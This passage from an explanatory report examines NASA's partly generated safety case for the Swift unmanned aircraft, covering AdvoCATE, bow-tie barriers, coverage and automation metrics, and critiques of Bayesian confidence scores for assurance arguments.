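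The table-based method became another use of patterns. Colleagues at Ames applied it to a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft and generated an argument with well over 2,000 boxes from more than 500 requirements. This is better evidence than the excerpts from the Swift's tables that the method can handle large systems.

Other work moved away from proofs about code. In 2015, Denney and Pai built a preliminary argument for an unmanned rotorcraft weighing up to 1,000 lb. They analysed the hazards and then drew bow-tie diagrams, which put an undesired event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on each side prevent the event or limit the harm.

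One such event was losing control of the rotorcraft near the edge of its permitted area. Autorotation, in which air flowing through the unpowered rotors slows the fall, was one barrier against an uncontrolled descent. The argument led to a requirement that the rotor controls allow rapid entry into autorotation after a power failure. It did not show that a particular design met the requirements, because that was outside the scope of the work.

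Denney and Pai also used AdvoCATE to organise a safety argument for a ground-based detect-and-avoid system, which uses radar to detect other aircraft so that the crew of an unmanned aircraft can keep clear of them. In the rotorcraft paper, they described such systems as a possible way to support flights beyond the pilot's sight, for which the FAA required a safety case. The published evidence for avoiding other aircraft includes operating procedures, an altitude-reporting transponder and warnings to nearby airports. An argument about a single line of code would have been a small part of such a safety case, because safety depended largely on what people did.

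NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) presented AdvoCATE as a response to the growing use of assurance cases, which include safety cases. An Assured Autonomy page describes a tool that combines arguments with hazard analysis, requirements, bow-tie diagrams and verification results.

By June 2024, AdvoCATE could also calculate risk from the barriers, as slides titled *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024) explain. For one threat and two barriers, the calculation is

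P(event) = P(threat) × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails)

If the threat has a probability of 1 in 100 and each of the two barriers fails 1 time in 10, the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, assuming the barriers fail independently. If they always failed together, for example because of a shared power failure, the probability would be 1 in 1,000. The risk figures therefore need an argument that the barriers are independent, like the one the 2015 rotorcraft argument gave in a separate module.

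Others have since built on the work with formal methods. *Reasoning with Assurance Arguments under Uncertainty*, which cites Denney and Pai, describes a way to reason about formal and non-formal evidence in one assurance case, using type theory, a logic of argumentation and a model of how errors propagate. The paper applies this method to real avionics certification evidence. The method includes uncertainty in the reasoning itself, whereas in the AutoCert arguments a verification condition either has a proof or does not, and doubts about the assumptions appear as separate claims.

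Industry has also begun to automate the work around assurance cases. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* (Castillo-Effen and Traub, 2026) describes how Lockheed Martin had begun introducing a system called ArcCert with support from DARPA, the American defence research agency. ArcCert is used from the start of a development programme and automates much of the gathering and organising of material for software approval.

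## What the authors measured and what they learned

NASA's contract required Denney and colleagues to measure three properties of the safety case: how well it covered the target safety requirements, how much of it they had generated automatically, and how easy it was to understand. They calculated figures for coverage and automation but only proposed a formula for understandability. They also estimated how much confidence one claim deserved, using a method that two other NASA researchers later criticised.

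### Coverage

Denney and colleagues counted a claim as developed if a complete chain of argument linked it to evidence. Each coverage measure divides the number of developed claims by the total number of claims in some part of the argument:

| Measure | Developed claims | All claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in the argument | 157 | 220 | 0.71 |
| Claims about hazards | 151 | 204 | 0.74 |
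| Claims under high-level requirements | 148 | 184 | 0.80 |
| Claims under low-level requirements | 136 | 154 | 0.88 |

The argument dealt with only two of the 14 component failures considered in the hazard analysis. Avionics failure had 149 developed claims and actuator failure had two. The other 12 failures had no claims, so they did not lower the score in the second row, and that score does not mean that the argument dealt with three-quarters of the hazards. Similarly, the figure of 0.80 covers only A2, the requirement for safe manoeuvres, which was one of six high-level requirements.

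Denney and colleagues acknowledged that the true coverage was lower. If each missing hazard had a single undeveloped claim, hazard coverage would fall to 151/216, or 0.70. The same correction for the missing requirements gives 0.78. These corrections are small because they assume the minimum of one claim each. The two hazards in the argument averaged 102 claims each, and if the other 12 needed as many, coverage would be 0.11. Denney and colleagues noted that nobody can know in advance how many claims a hazard will need, and recommended reporting the share of hazards treated, 2/14 or 0.14, alongside the hazard coverage of 0.74.

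Generated claims also raise the scores. Without the 154 claims under the low-level requirements, 66 hand-written claims remain. Only 21 of those are developed, so coverage of the hand-written part, which connects the software to the safety of the aircraft, is about 0.32.

If the team had also verified the rudder signal and so added 100 claims about avionics failure, 88 of them developed, hazard coverage would have risen from 0.74 to 0.79, even though the argument would still have addressed only two hazards. Acknowledging each missing hazard with an "undeveloped" box would have lowered hazard coverage.

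Denney and colleagues also reported "perfect coverage" of the low-level requirements, although their own coverage figure was 0.88 and 18 of the 154 claims were not developed. They called the coverage perfect because all the developed claims end in evidence or a verification condition, but this is true of developed claims by definition. The undeveloped claims may be unsupported assumptions, or conditions that the provers had not yet proved when the team counted.

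### Automation

Denney and colleagues' first measure of automation is the share of claims that the tools generated, 152 out of 220, or 0.69. They took the 152 from the total for the low-level requirements, but their coverage table lists that total as 154. The discrepancy hardly matters, since 154 would give 0.70.

The second measure is the share of the relevant code that AutoCert processed. The aileron and elevator requirements involved 51 lines, and AutoCert processed 47 of them, or 0.92. It missed the other four because nobody had written schemas for them. The controller's source file has at least 542 lines, so this score does not mean that AutoCert processed most of the autopilot.

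Neither measure shows how much work the tools saved, because they count claims and lines rather than hours. People still had to write the schemas and axioms, derive the requirements and inspect the result. Denney and colleagues thought tools might be able to generate the remaining 31% of the claims too, and their later rules for converting hazard tables were a step toward this.

### Understandability

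Denney and colleagues thought understandability was hard to measure mainly because the result would depend on who did the rating. For example, an expert in flight control may find a claim about roll error obvious and a verification condition baffling, while a logician may find the opposite.

They proposed that readers rate each element of the argument on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The understandability of the claims would then be

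number of claims with a rating ÷ number of elements of all types

They meant the formula to give the proportion of claims that readers could understand. As written, however, it counts a claim rated "very low" as much as one rated "very high". It also divides by the number of elements of all types, so the result would be below 1 even if readers understood every claim. Denney and colleagues reported no ratings. Comprehensibility was also a theme of *Perspectives on software safety case development for unmanned aircraft* (2012), an account of experience with a partly generated safety case.

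The missing ratings matter because critics doubt that formalised arguments help readers. Denney and colleagues argued that safety cases rarely go down to the level of code and usually leave many details implicit. They believed that a detailed argument helps people communicate and keep track of how each piece of data fits into the whole.

Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalising assurance arguments in *Formal Assurance Arguments* and found that none gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Three of the papers, by Denney and various colleagues, were about generating arguments from proofs. Graydon pointed out that Denney and colleagues had not shown any advantage over a hand-written argument, and had themselves complained that converting proofs directly produced too much detail. It was also unclear how much effort generating the arguments saved, because engineers usually just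 cite the proof as evidence.

Graydon was more broadly concerned that safety arguments also have to serve managers, operators and engineers who later modify the system, many of whom cannot read formal logic. Formalisation also cannot remove the uncertainty about whether a team has found every hazard. A formal argument can take "all hazards have been identified" as a premise and reason strictly from it, but the premise itself remains uncertain.

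The objection about hazards barely applies to the Swift argument, which used formal proof only for the code and left the hazard argument in English. The objection about readers is harder to answer. The generated argument helped put an unsupported assumption about the starting waypoint on AdvoCATE's to-do list, but engineers could also have attached a plain list of assumptions to the proof.

Graydon called for experiments to settle the question. Researchers could plant an error in both the generated argument and the proof with a list of assumptions, give each version to a different group of reviewers, and compare how many in each group find it.

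### Confidence in one claim

Denney and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a reviewer should be that the autopilot correctly computes the angle of attack. The same example appears in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, where Denney and Pai, with Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, proposed that such numbers should add to the written argument rather than replace it.

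The claim depends on three others: the Pitot probe supplies correct readings, the specification is correct, and the code correctly implements the specification. The evidence is the probe's datasheets, wind-tunnel calibration, an expert review of the formula, and a proof from AutoCert.

Denney and colleagues modelled the sources of uncertainty with a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities by probabilities. Each quantity is a level of confidence between 0 and 1, with 0.6 to 0.8 labelled "high" and anything above 0.8 "very high". For each input, they chose a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, centred on the confidence in that input and wider where they were less sure of that figure. The network combines the inputs using weighted averages.

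They did not publish all the settings. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found values by trial and error that closely reproduced the published results:

| Input | Centre of the curve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The probe rarely fails | 0.85 | Datasheets |
| The calibration is accurate | 0.95 | Wind-tunnel data |
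| The formula is correct | 0.85 | Expert judgment |
| The proof is correct | 0.90 | Judgment of the verification tools' developers |
| The argument is sufficient | 0.50 | Judgment |
| The context is appropriate | 0.50 | Judgment |

For the calibration, Denney and colleagues had given 0.9, which makes little difference to the result.

The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Confidence in the specification is the average for the calibration and the formula, 0.90.
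2. Confidence in the computation is the average for the specification and the proof, also 0.90.
3. Confidence in the argument itself is the average of the last two inputs, 0.50.
4. Overall confidence is (0.85 + 0.50 + 2 × 0.90)/4, or about 0.79, because the computation counts double.

Most of the curves are centred near 1, so cutting them off at 1 removes more from the top than from the bottom. This lowers the result to about 0.73. Denney and colleagues reported 0.7257, which is "high", and called it a prior confidence, meaning it could change as further evidence came in.

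Four of the six inputs were subjective, and so were the weights. Denney and colleagues thought equal weights were a reasonable starting point but wrote that the choice needed more investigation. They also found it difficult to turn an expert's opinion into a probability curve.

A more basic problem is that Denney and colleagues introduced the example by saying that the autopilot needs the correct angle of attack to function safely, but by their own description of the aircraft, neither the autopilot nor the flight management system uses the measured angle. The aircraft does send the value to the ground station, so an error could still mislead the crew.

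Denney and colleagues had written this version of the argument to illustrate the method. They described the proof as "to be supplied", and their published proofs concern the aileron and elevator signals instead. The 0.7257 therefore shows how the calculation works but does not measure the Swift's safety.

### Can such a number be trusted?

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for quantifying confidence and found cases where nine of them gave implausible results. For the Swift example, they supposed that operators had seen the probe fail more often than the argument allowed, so they set the confidence that it rarely fails to almost zero and reran the network. Confidence in the overall claim fell only from "high" to "medium", even though that claim depends on the probe.

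Averaging causes this. The probe has a quarter of the weight, so even a useless probe can lower the result by no more than 0.25. Multiplication would avoid the problem, since a factor of zero makes the product zero. But multiplying the six inputs in the table gives 0.15, or "very low", even when the probe works, while averaging gives "high" on the same evidence.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that nobody has a trustworthy source for the inputs, and that the method does not specify how much confidence is enough to put a system into service. They worried that people would trust a number more than it deserved. Denney and colleagues had called their work preliminary and had not proposed using the number alone to approve an aircraft. But they did suggest that the number could help a regulator decide whether to accept an argument, and the probe example is a serious objection to that use.

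The most direct reply, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), proposes a different method. Reviewers first look for reasons the argument might fail and check that its logic is sound. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes. If a probe were known to fail too often, they would reject the claim that it rarely fails and would not calculate confidence until someone had fixed the problem.

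This reply does not resolve the problem with the Swift network. Bloomfield and Rushby called that kind of network "impoverished" because it copies the structure of the argument. The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that it can show how supporting claims depend on each other, but the Swift network treats the probe's calibration and reliability as independent, even though damage to the probe could affect both.

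Bloomfield and Rushby's own method still depends on subjective estimates. They defend numbers as a way to compare arguments and decide where to spend effort, and they give a formula for including doubt about an argument in an estimate of risk:

risk = C × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − C) × (risk if it is wrong)

where C is the confidence in the argument. Suppose the risk of an accident is one in a million per flight hour if the argument is right and one in a thousand if it is wrong. With C at 0.7257, the overall risk is about one in 3,600. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a confidence that counts as "high" on the Swift scale could be far too low.

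### Lessons for building safety cases

Denney and colleagues concluded that engineers have to connect the correctness of software to hazards in the wider system. They observed that much earlier work on formal methods in safety cases had ignored the safety side. They also recognised that the constants in the code need justification from outside the code. For example, the autopilot's maximum and minimum flare altitudes are set to 100 and 50 feet, and someone who understands the aircraft has to explain why these numbers are safe. The preliminary safety case did not yet cover all such constants.

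That made access to experts a bottleneck. The researchers had limited knowledge of aircraft, and the Swift's developers were helpful but not always available. In a table of the autopilot's constants, for example, the researchers suggested that the aircraft's bank angle might be the reason for the 45° cap on heading corrections, and added a question mark.

The size of the argument was another difficulty. The 51 lines of code led to 154 claims, or about three per line. At that rate, a program of 10,000 lines would need about 30,000 claims. Denney and colleagues warned that the number could grow even faster, because larger software has more requirements to satisfy. They copied each verification condition into every part of the argument that needed it. Sharing one box would have saved space but risked what they called "spaghetti diagrams". They wanted tools that could hide detail and answer queries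 about the argument, and AdvoCATE later gained both functions.

They also suggested two ways to get unwritten assumptions and judgments into the safety case. One was a standard format for stating what each piece of evidence shows, assumes and depends on, so that a tool could assemble more of the argument automatically. The other was to restrict the wording of claims so that expert opinion could support only certain kinds. For instance, an expert might be allowed to judge that two sensors are similar, but not that the aircraft is safe.

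Denney and colleagues argued that engineers should build the safety case while they develop the system. If they wait until the software is finished, the safety case can reveal risks only after the design has become hard to change. The Swift was already under development when the researchers began their work.

Generating the argument makes it only partly easier to keep up with changes. If an engineer lowered the autopilot's bank limit from 40° to 30°, AutoCert could analyse the new code. But its proof does not cover the limit, so the generated argument would probably look the same, and any hand-written claim that mentions 40° would stay wrong until somebody noticed. Denney and colleagues therefore wanted tools that highlight differences between versions and conflicts with the hand-written parts. They also hoped to find ways to show that a safe aircraft remains safe after a change, and to reuse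 parts of the safety case for the group's other aircraft.
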